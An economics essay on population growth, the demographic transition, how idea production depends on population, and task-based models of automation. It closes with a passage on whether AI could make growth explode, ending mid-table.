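In 1960 the population loop still seemed to be speeding up. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026. That was von Foerster's birthday, and the population scientist Joel Cohen calls the exact date a joke in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper itself gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

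Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people can communicate and so cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster instead of being slowed by competition for food. This makes growth hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when the population would become infinite.

| Middle of year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions, UN estimates) | Yearly growth on the curve |
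|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 268% |

The figure of 8.3 billion is the UN estimate that dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) reported in July. Actual population stayed above the curve until about 1993, but its growth rate fell below the curve's much earlier. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the curve implied. By 1980 growth had slowed to 1.8%, compared with the curve's 2.1%. The extra people from the 1960s kept the total close to the curve for more than a decade after growth stopped accelerating.

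Von Foerster and his co-authors expected farmers to keep up with demand and thought crowding would be the problem. They wanted governments to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The world's birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Some governments, notably China's, limited family size, but birth rates also fell in countries that never tried to.

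### The demographic transition

In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow. After that, higher income no longer brings more children. The population grows fastest between the two declines. In Britain, the death rate began its long fall around 1793 and the birth rate around 1884. In Turkey, the two dates are 1917 and 1959.

These dates come from *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026), which describes each country's birth rate as a high plateau, a straight-line decline and a low plateau, and does the same for its death rate. The table groups countries by when their birth rates began to fall. Income is in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for price differences.

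| Start of the fall in births | Births per 1,000 people at the start | Income per person at the start | Average length of completed declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | 42 | $1,760 | over 150 years |
| 1870–1900 | 37 | $2,923 | 90 years |
| 1900–1930 | 36 | $1,910 | 85 years |
| 1930–1960 | 40 | $2,871 | 50 years |
| 1960–1990 | 45 | $2,844 | 35 years |
| After 1990 | 47 | $1,371 | about 10 years |

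The last column overstates the acceleration because it includes only completed declines, and a decline that began after 1990 can be complete only if it was unusually fast. But later declines are still steeper when Fernández-Villaverde and Guner include unfinished ones. The income column shows no threshold at which families begin to have fewer children. Its figures are averages, and countries whose births began to fall after 1960 ranged from very poor to rich.

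In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, final version 2000), Galor and Weil measure how the use of extra output changed in Western Europe. Between 1500 and 1820, population grew two thirds as fast as output, leaving one third of output growth to raise income per person. Population grew 40% as fast as output between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990. The link weakened over more than a century, and at first population growth still sped up because output growth had risen so much.

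### Fewer children with more schooling

Galor and Weil explain both the rise and the fall of population growth with one model. Like Kremer's model, it starts with larger populations producing ideas faster, and then adds schooling.

1. **Technology changes faster.** When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents. When methods keep changing, what the parents know becomes less useful, and the ability to judge new methods becomes more valuable.
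2. **Schooling pays better.** Parents care about the total earning power of their children. Schooling that doubles the time a child takes to raise is worthwhile only if it at least doubles what the child can earn. In a static economy it does not.
3. **Parents have fewer children.** Time spent on one child's education is not available for raising another.
4. **Educated children speed up technology.** This raises the return to schooling again, so the process reinforces itself.

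Faster technical change also raises wages, which at first has the opposite effect on births. The number of children per parent in the model is

time available for children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

Suppose parents would like to spend 30% of their working lives on children, and an unschooled child takes 15%. In the model, each child has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. A poor parent who has to work 85% of the time to survive has 15% left, enough for one child. If wages rise by 21%, the parent has to work only 70% of the time to survive and can raise two children. The population then doubles every generation, as Malthus would expect.

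Further wage rises make it easier to support children, but they also raise the earnings that a parent gives up by staying at home. In this model the two effects cancel, so parents have no more children. If schooling then adds another 15% of a parent's time per child, the 30% of time that each parent spends on children is again enough for only one. The population stops growing, though families are richer than before.

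English history fits this sequence. Marriage and birth rates rose with incomes until births peaked in 1871. Yearly births per 1,000 women of childbearing age then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. But many other things changed in the same decades, so the timing alone doesn't show that schooling caused the fall in births.

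### Income, child deaths, women's wages and culture

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1960 that rising income itself reduced births, because richer parents lose more earnings when they look after children. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, objects that births fell in the same decade in Western European countries with very different incomes. These countries had similar growth rates, between 1.0% and 1.6% a year, as the schooling explanation requires. Galor also cites Tommy Murphy's study of France between 1876 and 1896, which found that more education was associated with fewer births, while higher income was associated with more births after accounting for education, mortality and the gap between men's and women's literacy.

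Falling child mortality is another possible explanation, since parents need fewer births to have the family they want when fewer children die, but the timing fits poorly. In England, mortality started to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before births began their sustained decline, and births increased for much of that time. In France and the United States, births began to fall before child deaths did.

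The more basic problem is that a fall in child deaths can explain fewer births without explaining fewer surviving children, and population growth depends on the number who survive. For lower mortality to have reduced that number, parents must have been having extra children as insurance against deaths, and then cut births by more than enough to offset the improvement in survival. The economist Matthias Doepke calculated that the fall in English child mortality between 1861 and 1951 should by itself have increased the number of surviving children, but that number fell sharply.

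The best test of the schooling explanation comes from the American South, where a campaign around 1910 eradicated hookworm, an intestinal parasite that made it harder for children to learn. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that births fell where the campaign raised the return to schooling. Hookworm rarely killed anyone and few adults had it, so changes in child survival or parents' earnings can't easily explain the fall in births. The result shows that parents have fewer children when the return to schooling rises, but it doesn't show that technical change raised that return in Europe.

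Women's wages probably mattered as well. If mothers do most of the childcare, a rise in women's pay relative to men's raises the cost of a child more than it raises family income. Paul Schultz found that rising relative wages for women helped reduce births in Sweden, and Murphy found fewer births in France where women's literacy was closer to men's. This explanation is hard to separate from schooling because the two reinforce each other. Daughters with more education can earn more, so they give up more income if they have children.

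In his review, Galor favours these two theories, both of which he helped to develop, and gives less attention to the spread of ideas about family size. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner test this last explanation by predicting the year in which each country's birth rate began to fall. Income alone predicts the timing poorly, scoring 0.08 on a measure of fit where 1 would be perfect. Adding the number of countries where birth rates had already started to fall raises the score to 0.36. Earlier declines mattered most in countries that were both nearby and similar in language, and hardly at all in countries that were only one or the other.

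Parents may therefore have had fewer children because they copied people they could observe and talk to. But neighbours with similar languages also tend to share schools, trade and technology, and places near Britain industrialised early. The schooling theory would therefore predict some of the same pattern, and Fernández-Villaverde and Guner do not claim to separate the mechanisms.

British births began to fall about 75 years before the contraceptive pill, so modern contraception cannot have started the decline in Europe. It better explains later declines. Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro argue that family planning programmes and changing norms did much to reduce births in developing countries after the 1960s. That would help to explain why countries where births began to fall after 1990 had less than half the income of the previous group when the decline started. The evidence is strongest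 for schooling and women's pay as causes in the first countries to change, while imitation and policy seem more important in those that followed.

### Below replacement

None of these theories gives a reason for fertility to stop falling at the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant (about 2.1 in rich countries). In 2023, 71% of people lived in countries at or below that rate, up from 45% in 2013, according to a US Census Bureau report described in Inland News Today's *Worldwide population hits ‘tipping point’ earlier than expected* (2026).

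The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They put the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.2 children per woman, because more girls in poor countries die before adulthood, and estimate that fertility has already fallen to roughly that level. In the UN's central projection, fertility doesn't fall to the replacement rate for another two decades.

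Recent births support the lower forecast. In 37 countries with new data, parents had 1.65 million (9.3%) fewer children than the UN had projected. But a forecast for 2056 also depends on how many children today's children will have, and demographers have no earlier case of worldwide fertility this low to learn from.

The current decline in fertility is also hard to explain with the theories above. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find it concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women, and conclude that no standard explanation fits. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. They add that small changes in behaviour can move the average a long way, because children come in whole numbers. Suppose ten women would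 have had 18 children in total. If two stop at two children instead of three, another has one instead of two, and another has none instead of two, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

Differences in fertility compound over generations. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman and generations are 30 years apart, a country averaging 1.8 eventually shrinks by about 0.5% a year, and one averaging 1.3 by about 1.6%. Singapore's rate was 0.87 in 2025. If that lasted and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about 41% as large as the one before.

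### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Cutting the link between output and population changes what Kremer's general model of invention implies. There, technology (A) grows at the rate g × L^λ / A^d, where L is the population, λ the effect of extra people and d how fast ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that L grows by n a year whatever happens to technology. The growth rate of A is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

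growth rate of A = λ × n / d

A steadily growing population therefore makes income per person grow steadily. If the population stops growing, income growth slows towards zero, unless a rising share of people work in research.

This result depends heavily on d. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates d by comparing growth with the research effort behind it. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not risen. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, has thus halved about every 13 years. With λ at 1, this corresponds to a d of about 3, so 1% yearly growth in technology requires research effort to grow by 3% a year.

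Bloom and his co-authors find the same pattern in particular industries. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have kept rising at fairly steady rates, but only because research on them grew several-fold. But the value of d varies greatly across industries. It is only about 0.2 for chips, because the extra research brought an enormous improvement.

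*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this interpretation. It links patents to American firms over more than four decades and finds that researchers have become better at producing patents, with no general fall in high-quality ones. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth has been fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents has declined. This suggests that part of the apparent fall in research productivity has other causes, and that a d of 3 may be too high. But patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and growth is still no faster even though there are far more researchers.

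Research effort could grow faster than population because more people went to university and a larger share of them became researchers. Galor and Weil's self-reinforcing schooling works similarly, with more education per person taking the place of more people. Neither trend can continue for ever, since the share of people in research cannot exceed 100% and more years in school leave fewer for work.

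### A shrinking population

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, as Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out. If the population instead shrinks by m a year, and the share of people in research stays the same, the flow of new ideas dwindles. Technology approaches a ceiling:

final A / initial A = (1 + d × g₀ / (λ × m))^(1/d)

where g₀ is the initial growth rate of technology. The table uses λ = 1, d = 3 and g₀ = 1% a year.

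| Population change per year | Technology after 100 years (now = 1) | After 500 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.83 | 7.6 | Grows by 0.33% a year |
| 0 | 1.59 | 2.5 | Keeps growing, but ever more slowly |
| −0.5% (1.8 children per woman) | 1.50 | 1.87 | Stops at 1.91 |
| −1.6% (1.3 children per woman) | 1.36 | 1.42 | Stops at 1.42 |

During the first century, a falling population makes only a modest difference compared with a constant one, because diminishing returns slow growth in both cases. Over longer periods, growth continues without limit if the population is constant but stops if it keeps falling, leaving technology at a ceiling. A lower d, which means that ideas get harder to find more slowly, raises this ceiling but does not remove it. Even if ideas never became harder to find (d = 0), technology in the country with 1.8 children per woman would stop at 7.4 times its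 present level.

Two effects outside this calculation would raise income per person. A smaller population has more land per person, but if land's share of output were 5%, a population decline of 1% a year would add only 0.05% a year to income per person. A shortage of young workers may also encourage labour-saving machines, as Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues argue. But if the whole world's population were shrinking, there would be no ideas from elsewhere to replace those of the missing inventors.

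Jones also models families that choose how many children to have. Parents ignore the ideas their children may contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could in principle correct this with subsidies, but *The End of Economic Growth?* finds that if it waits too long, even the best policy from then on may leave the population shrinking towards zero and living standards stagnant. This result assumes that only people produce new ideas, so machines that could do research would change it even if births did not rise.

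## How do models explain when a task passes from people to machines?

Machines can make up for a shortage of people only in work that machines can do and that firms find worth automating. Economists therefore model production as a set of tasks, each a step that a worker or, if the technology exists, a machine can do. On a wheat farm, the tasks include ploughing, sowing, harvesting, threshing, keeping the accounts and selling the grain.

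### A worker or a machine?

A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine's output per dollar of rent is at least the worker's output per dollar of wage:

machine's output / rent ≥ worker's output / wage

Rent here means the full cost of using the machine for a day, including interest and wear, even if the farmer owns it. The table applies the rule to ploughing, using invented figures that leave out the horses and the tractor's driver.

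| | Worker | Worker's acres per dollar | Tractor | Tractor's acres per dollar | Who ploughs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 acres for $4 | 0.50 | 8 acres for $20 | 0.40 | Worker |
| Wages rise | 2 acres for $6 | 0.33 | 8 acres for $20 | 0.40 | Tractor |
| Tractors improve | 2 acres for $4 | 0.50 | 12 acres for $20 | 0.60 | Tractor |
| Tractors get cheaper | 2 acres for $4 | 0.50 | 8 acres for $15 | 0.53 | Tractor |

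At the starting point, the tractor does four times as much work as the worker but costs five times as much, so the farmer keeps the worker. The choice depends only on these two ratios, so where wages are low, a tractor can be the wrong choice even if it ploughs far faster than any person.

The ratio of rent to wages is roughly the same for every task on a farm, but the machine's advantage over a person varies from task to task. So when wages rise, machines take over the tasks in which they have the largest advantage and leave the others to people. Before the Farmall, a tractor could hardly weed corn, so farmers would not have used one for that task at any realistic wage. In the dispute over why tractors spread slowly, Manuelli and Seshadri stressed wages and the average quality of tractors, while Gross stressed how well tractors did particular tasks. Both explanations fit the same inequality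 between the machine's advantage and the ratio of rent to wages.

### Do machines raise the wages that make them worthwhile?

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the first model of tasks passing from people to machines to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. Joseph Zeira later made it part of a theory of growth in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). The model takes the invention of new machines as given, and firms decide whether to adopt them. A tractor can be profitable where workers earn $6 a day but not where they earn $4, so the same invention helps only the richer country. Adoption therefore widens existing productivity gaps between countries.

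In Zeira's model, automation also encourages more automation. When machines take over some tasks, the economy gets more of those tasks done, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Wages rise, and machines that used to be too expensive become worth using. A tractor that rents for $20 has to plough 10 acres a day to compete with a $4 worker, but only 6.7 acres to compete with a $6 worker.

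Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, makes invention endogenous as well. Inventors can design a machine for any task at no cost and do so as soon as firms want to buy it, but the machines themselves are more expensive for some tasks than for others. The process continues for ever only if

a / b > 1 + ρ

where a is the general productivity of the economy, b is an average of what machines cost across all tasks, and ρ is the return that people require before they will save. Long-run growth is then a / (b × (1 + ρ)) − 1 per period, where a period is the life of a machine. If ρ is 0.2, an economy with a/b of 1.5 eventually grows by 25% per period, while one with a/b of 1.1 stops growing. In a very unproductive economy, wages are so low that nobody buys the first machine. Monopolies have a similar effect, because they raise profits at the expense of wages. Zeira suggests, tentatively,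 that the gains from the discovery of America or the end of feudal monopolies could have started the Industrial Revolution in this way.

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the opposite effect, which San also describes. Automation makes labour cheaper, which slows further automation. If machines take over harvesting and the displaced workers look for other jobs, the wage for ploughing may fall from $4 to $3. The tractor would then have to plough 13.3 acres a day instead of 10 to be worth using.

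In one model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have an advantage over machines. When labour gets cheaper, creating new tasks becomes more profitable and automation becomes less profitable. If machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms still end up automating everything. Otherwise the two kinds of research balance each other, and people keep a stable share of the work.

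Whether automation raises or lowers wages depends on how much output it adds. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and each task accounts for the same share of income, as in Zeira's 2006 model. If machines take over another 1% of all tasks, labour's share of income falls from 50% to 49%. Wages then fall by 2% if output stays the same, and output must rise by about 2% to prevent any fall. A machine that only just breaks even adds almost nothing to output when the firm first uses it, so wages fall at first. They recover if firms then build more machines, as they do in Zeira's model, or if the machines keep getting better.

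Zeira's original model implies, contrary to the facts, that labour's share of income falls to zero as machines take over more tasks and that total factor productivity does not grow. Nakamura and Zeira correct both by adding a continuous supply of new tasks for people. They conclude that unemployment due to automation will eventually disappear. For wages to stay high enough to make automation worthwhile, new tasks have to appear faster than machines take over old ones, so each automated task displaces a smaller share of workers. If machines take over one task a year, for example, they displace 2% of workers when people do 50 tasks, but only 0.5% when people do 200. The conclusion about unemployment depends on the assumption that labour's share of income never approaches zero, which is much of what people who worry about automation dispute.

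### More tasks for machines, or better machines?

How much automation adds to output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Nakamura and Zeira's model requires σ to be above 1, because otherwise firms would not want to add new tasks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, ploughing faster does little for a farm that cannot harvest what it grows. A task that holds back total output because it improves slowly is called a weak link.

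In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones study automation with weak links. They take as given the pace at which machines take over tasks, and assume that neither machines nor people get better at any task. Growth can still continue because people move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50% to 60%, the same number of workers is spread over 40% of tasks instead of 50%, so each of those tasks gets 25% more labour. The existing machines have more tasks to cover, so each of their tasks gets 17% less capital.

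The extra labour matters more when weak links are the constraint. If people are equally productive at all the tasks they do, and machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, the effective productivity of labour grows by

x / (1 − σ)

With x at 2% and σ at 0.3, this is 2.9% a year, even though nobody has become better at anything.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) add machines that improve at different rates for different tasks. With σ below 1, a better machine lowers capital's share of income, because its product becomes abundant and cheap. For example, a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). Automation raises capital's share, because capital then earns income from more tasks. If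 the two effects offset each other, capital's share can stay constant and growth can be steady for a long time, even with many tasks still to automate. This helps to explain why two centuries of mechanisation have not reduced labour's share to zero.

The models differ in how much they explain.

| Model | Explained inside the model | Assumed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zeira (1998) | Which machines firms adopt, wages | Which machines exist |
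| Zeira (2006) | Adoption, wages, invention | The cost of a machine for each task, general productivity |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Adoption, wages, the split of research between automation and new tasks | How much better people are at newer tasks |
| Nakamura and Zeira | Adoption, wages, unemployment | The arrival of new machines and new tasks |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Output and shares of income | The pace of automation, productivity at each task |
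| Benjamin Jones and Liu, full version | Automation and better machines, as results of innovation | People's productivity at each task |
| Jones and Tonetti, study of the past | Which tasks firms automate | How fast machines and people improve |

Jones and Tonetti also make better machines endogenous in the second half of their paper, where they simulate the future.

### The gain comes after the switch

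Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so another essential task would be another possible weak link and could reduce output. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat a new tool as a new way of doing an old task, such as tilling the soil. The figures below come from their March 2026 version, which they describe as preliminary.

Automating a task does not raise productivity at the moment of the switch. In the ploughing example, if wages rise gradually from $4, the farmer switches to the tractor when they reach $5. At that wage, ploughing an acre costs $2.50 with either the worker or the tractor, so switching does not change the farmer's costs.

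The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Suppose that tractors get 4% better each year and people 0.5%, while wages and rents stay the same. After 20 years, ploughing an acre costs $1.14 by tractor, when it would have cost $2.26 by hand. Jones and Tonetti write TFP growth as

TFP growth = (other growth + growth of people's productivity) + capital share × (growth of machines' productivity − growth of people's productivity)

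One productivity term is an average over the tasks machines do, and the other is an average over the tasks people do. "Other growth" covers anything that raises output from all tasks. Machines' faster improvement contributes in proportion to the capital share, the part of income paid to owners of machines, buildings and other capital.

The formula also explains why productivity does not grow in Zeira's 2006 model. Firms adopt each machine as soon as it breaks even, and neither machines nor people improve afterwards, so every term in the formula is zero. Output grows only because people save and build more machines.

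Jones and Tonetti's other important result is that further improvements in machines soon add little to output if the machines stay on the same tasks. The table shows this for an economy with two equally important tasks, one done by a machine and the other by people, with σ at 0.3. The amounts of capital and labour are fixed, and people do not get better at their task.

| Machine's productivity | Total output | Capital share | Gain in output from a further 1% improvement |
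|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 17% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 0% | 0% |

The first doubling of the machine's productivity raises output by 25%, and all later improvements together add only another 8%. The other task now limits output, so growth can continue only if people get better at that task or a machine takes it over.

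In these results, how much growth is due to automation depends on what counts as automation. The switch from people to machines contributes nothing by itself, but machines' improvement after they take over a task may account for most of growth. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

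### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines and people improved in American private business between 1950 and 2023, and then calculate how much growth would have been lost if no further tasks had passed to machines.

1. **Start with official statistics.** TFP grew by 1.2% a year. The effective productivity of labour, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. The corresponding figure for capital fell by 1.0% a year. Machines did not get worse, but they had to cover more and more tasks.
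2. **Estimate the pace of automation.** Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far each was automated in different decades. The share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.
3. **Take out the effect of moving labour to fewer tasks.** With σ at 0.3, this is 1.7% / 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Subtracting it from 2.3% leaves −0.1% a year for people's own improvement and other growth combined.
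4. **Attribute the rest to machines.** TFP grew 1.3 percentage points faster than this baseline. Dividing by the average capital share of 35% implies that machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.
5. **Freeze the list of automated tasks.** Machines and people keep improving as before, but machines take over nothing new. The capital share then falls almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%, and the benefit of better machines disappears with it.

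The result that people hardly improved in seven decades is more plausible than it may seem because it excludes education, which the official statistics already count as an increase in labour. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate of 1950.

The table gives the results for all the sectors they study. The losses are minimum estimates.

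| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual TFP growth per year | Growth lost per year | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 1.0 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 0.9 points | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 1.0 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 0.8 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 0.9 points | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 2.5 points | 20% |

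The freeze in 1987 leaves less time for losses to build up, so the lower four rows are not directly comparable with the first two.

Freezing automation lowers growth in agriculture by almost as many percentage points as in private business. This is a much smaller share of farm growth, mainly because farm productivity grew nearly three times as fast. People's improvement and other sources, which would include better seed, added up to 1.5% a year to farm growth, compared with −0.1% in private business. Jones and Tonetti give two further reasons. Freezing automation reduces capital's share of farm income, which was 65.5% in 2021, to about 13% at most, not to zero. Farm machines also improved faster than people by a slightly smaller margin than in private business, 3.2 points a year.

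The 3.3% figure is much higher than the Department of Agriculture's 1.40% because Jones and Tonetti measure value added, which is output minus purchased materials such as fuel and fertiliser. The same improvement is a larger percentage of that smaller total.

The 28% loss comes only from tasks that passed to machines after 1950, such as most of the cotton picking. Tractors already supplied 88% of the pulling power on American farms by that year. When automation is frozen in 1950, farmers still use tractors for every task they already did, and those tractors go on improving until 2021, so the 28% does not measure what the tractor contributed. A freeze in 1910 would test that, but the study's farm data begin in 1950.

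The exercise also assumes that freezing automation would not change how fast machines and people improve. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have responded. Inventors who could not sell a cotton picker might have put more effort into better hoes and sacks for the people picking cotton, which would have reduced the loss. Others would have had less reason to improve machines that already did their tasks very cheaply, which would have increased the loss. The 87% therefore describes past growth but is a poor guide to what America would have looked like without further automation.

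### How much depends on ChatGPT?

The calculation depends on two numbers that official statistics do not provide, σ and the pace of automation. The table shows how the result changes when Jones and Tonetti vary them.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, private business (points per year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
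| Machines' lead over people, agriculture | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Growth lost by freezing automation, private business | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |
| Growth lost by freezing automation, agriculture | 22% | 28% | 39% | Not reported |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Higher values of σ increase the estimated role of automation, which is surprising, since weak links matter less when σ is higher. This happens because a higher σ raises x / (1 − σ) in step 3 of the calculation, so moving labour to fewer tasks explains more of the observed growth in labour's productivity. The calculation then attributes less to people's own improvement and more to machines.

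No one has measured σ directly, but economists have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour as a whole. One review of many studies puts the figure at 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution easier, so σ should be lower. This supports a value of 0.3 or less but doesn't determine the exact value.

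The choice of σ explains most of the change in the headline result during 2026. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, and freezing automation removed 134% of growth in private business and 39% in agriculture. By March they had reduced σ to 0.3 but kept the same estimates of how fast automation had proceeded. A summary of their February talk puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

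The pace of automation matters even more. If ChatGPT's estimate is twice the true rate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the case that automation was the main source of growth nearly disappears. Jones and Tonetti do not report the lost growth under this assumption, but it equals the fall in the capital share multiplied by the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement. The fall cannot exceed the capital share itself, so the minimum loss their method could establish would be only a few per cent of growth in private business and at most about 6% in agriculture. The true loss could be larger, but the method could not show that.

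Halving the rate has such a large effect because it lowers x / (1 − σ) from 2.4% to 1.2% a year. Even a σ of zero, the lowest possible value, would lower it only to 1.7%, and the January slides by Jones and Tonetti still give a loss of at least 45% of growth in private business for that case. The finding that much of past growth depended on continued automation therefore holds even if σ is low, but it might not hold if ChatGPT's estimate is far off. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called that estimate the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it.

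In Jones and Tonetti's published instructions, which use car making as the example, ChatGPT lists 100 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, then gives each a percentage for how far it was automated in each period. The estimate for a sector is the simple average of these percentages, so the way work is divided into tasks could introduce errors. Dividing assembly into twenty tasks and management into two would give a different average from doing the opposite. They intend to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but the March version gives no margin of error.

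Farming fits these instructions badly. They require every task to still exist today, which would exclude the care of working horses, a large part of the labour that tractors saved. They also define an automated task as one done "without human involvement", but nearly every tractor has had a driver. ChatGPT could give ploughing a partial score, but the instructions don't determine whether that score should be 50% or 95%.

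Jones and Tonetti also need to assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still do, which is easier to defend. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks at which people are slow take a lot of labour, so machines should tend to take over those first. San's evidence that inventors patented most for the tasks that used the most labour is consistent with this. But cotton picking took a huge amount of labour and was one of the last major field tasks to be mechanised. If such cases are common, the method overstates how much of labour's productivity growth came from automation, and so how far machines outpaced people.

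Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more basic objection. Coey considers the accounting very reasonable as a measure of past automation, but questions the assumption that each task belongs either to a machine or to a person. In many tasks the two work together, and a better machine makes the person more productive. A ploughman who exchanges a small tractor for a large one still steers but covers more ground in a day. If much of the growth since 1950 came this way, freezing the list of automated tasks would have reduced growth by less than Jones and Tonetti estimate, because people would have kept getting more productive at their own tasks as the machines improved.

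## Can machines replace population in the loop and make growth explode?

As long as people have to do some essential tasks, growth depends partly on how many people there are. Davidson imagines removing that limit. Suppose Google announces robots that can do any task a person can, at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and a society can increase it by using output to make more robots. Output would increase labour by providing chips, electricity and machinery, as it once did by providing food for more children.

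Davidson reaches the same conclusion by treating AI as capital. Extra laptops are worthless when nobody is free to use them, but advanced AI would supply both the laptop and its user, so the returns to more capital need not diminish. In many growth models, it is enough that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole rises above 1, even if robots are not perfect substitutes for people. Some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can then replace any worker.

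### Why the loop would accelerate

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) briefly derive why growth speeds up. They assume that machines do all the work and that society always spends the same fractions of output on new machines and on research. They then consider what happens when output doubles.

1. Twice the spending on machines eventually pays for twice as many of them. With unchanged technology, they produce twice as much, because a second set of factories can use the same ideas as the first.
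2. Twice the spending on research also improves technology. Ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply a d of about 3.1. Technology can then rise by 25% before the next improvement becomes twice as hard (1.25^3.1 = 2).
3. Together, the extra machines and ideas multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

A doubling of output thus pays for inputs that more than double it, and the next round is larger still. The general condition for growth to accelerate is

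λ / d + b > 1

where λ is the effect of extra research effort and b is the elasticity of output with respect to all reproducible physical inputs together. If doubling these inputs doubles output, b is 1. With λ/d at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as b is above 0.68.

We can apply the same test to earlier economies. The table assumes land's share of output is one third in a farming society and 5% in a rich country, where capital's share is one third.

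| Economy | λ/d | b | Sum | What a doubling of output pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming society, with Kremer's estimates of λ and d | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 6.35 times the output |
| Farming society, with ideas as hard to find as today | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.99 times |
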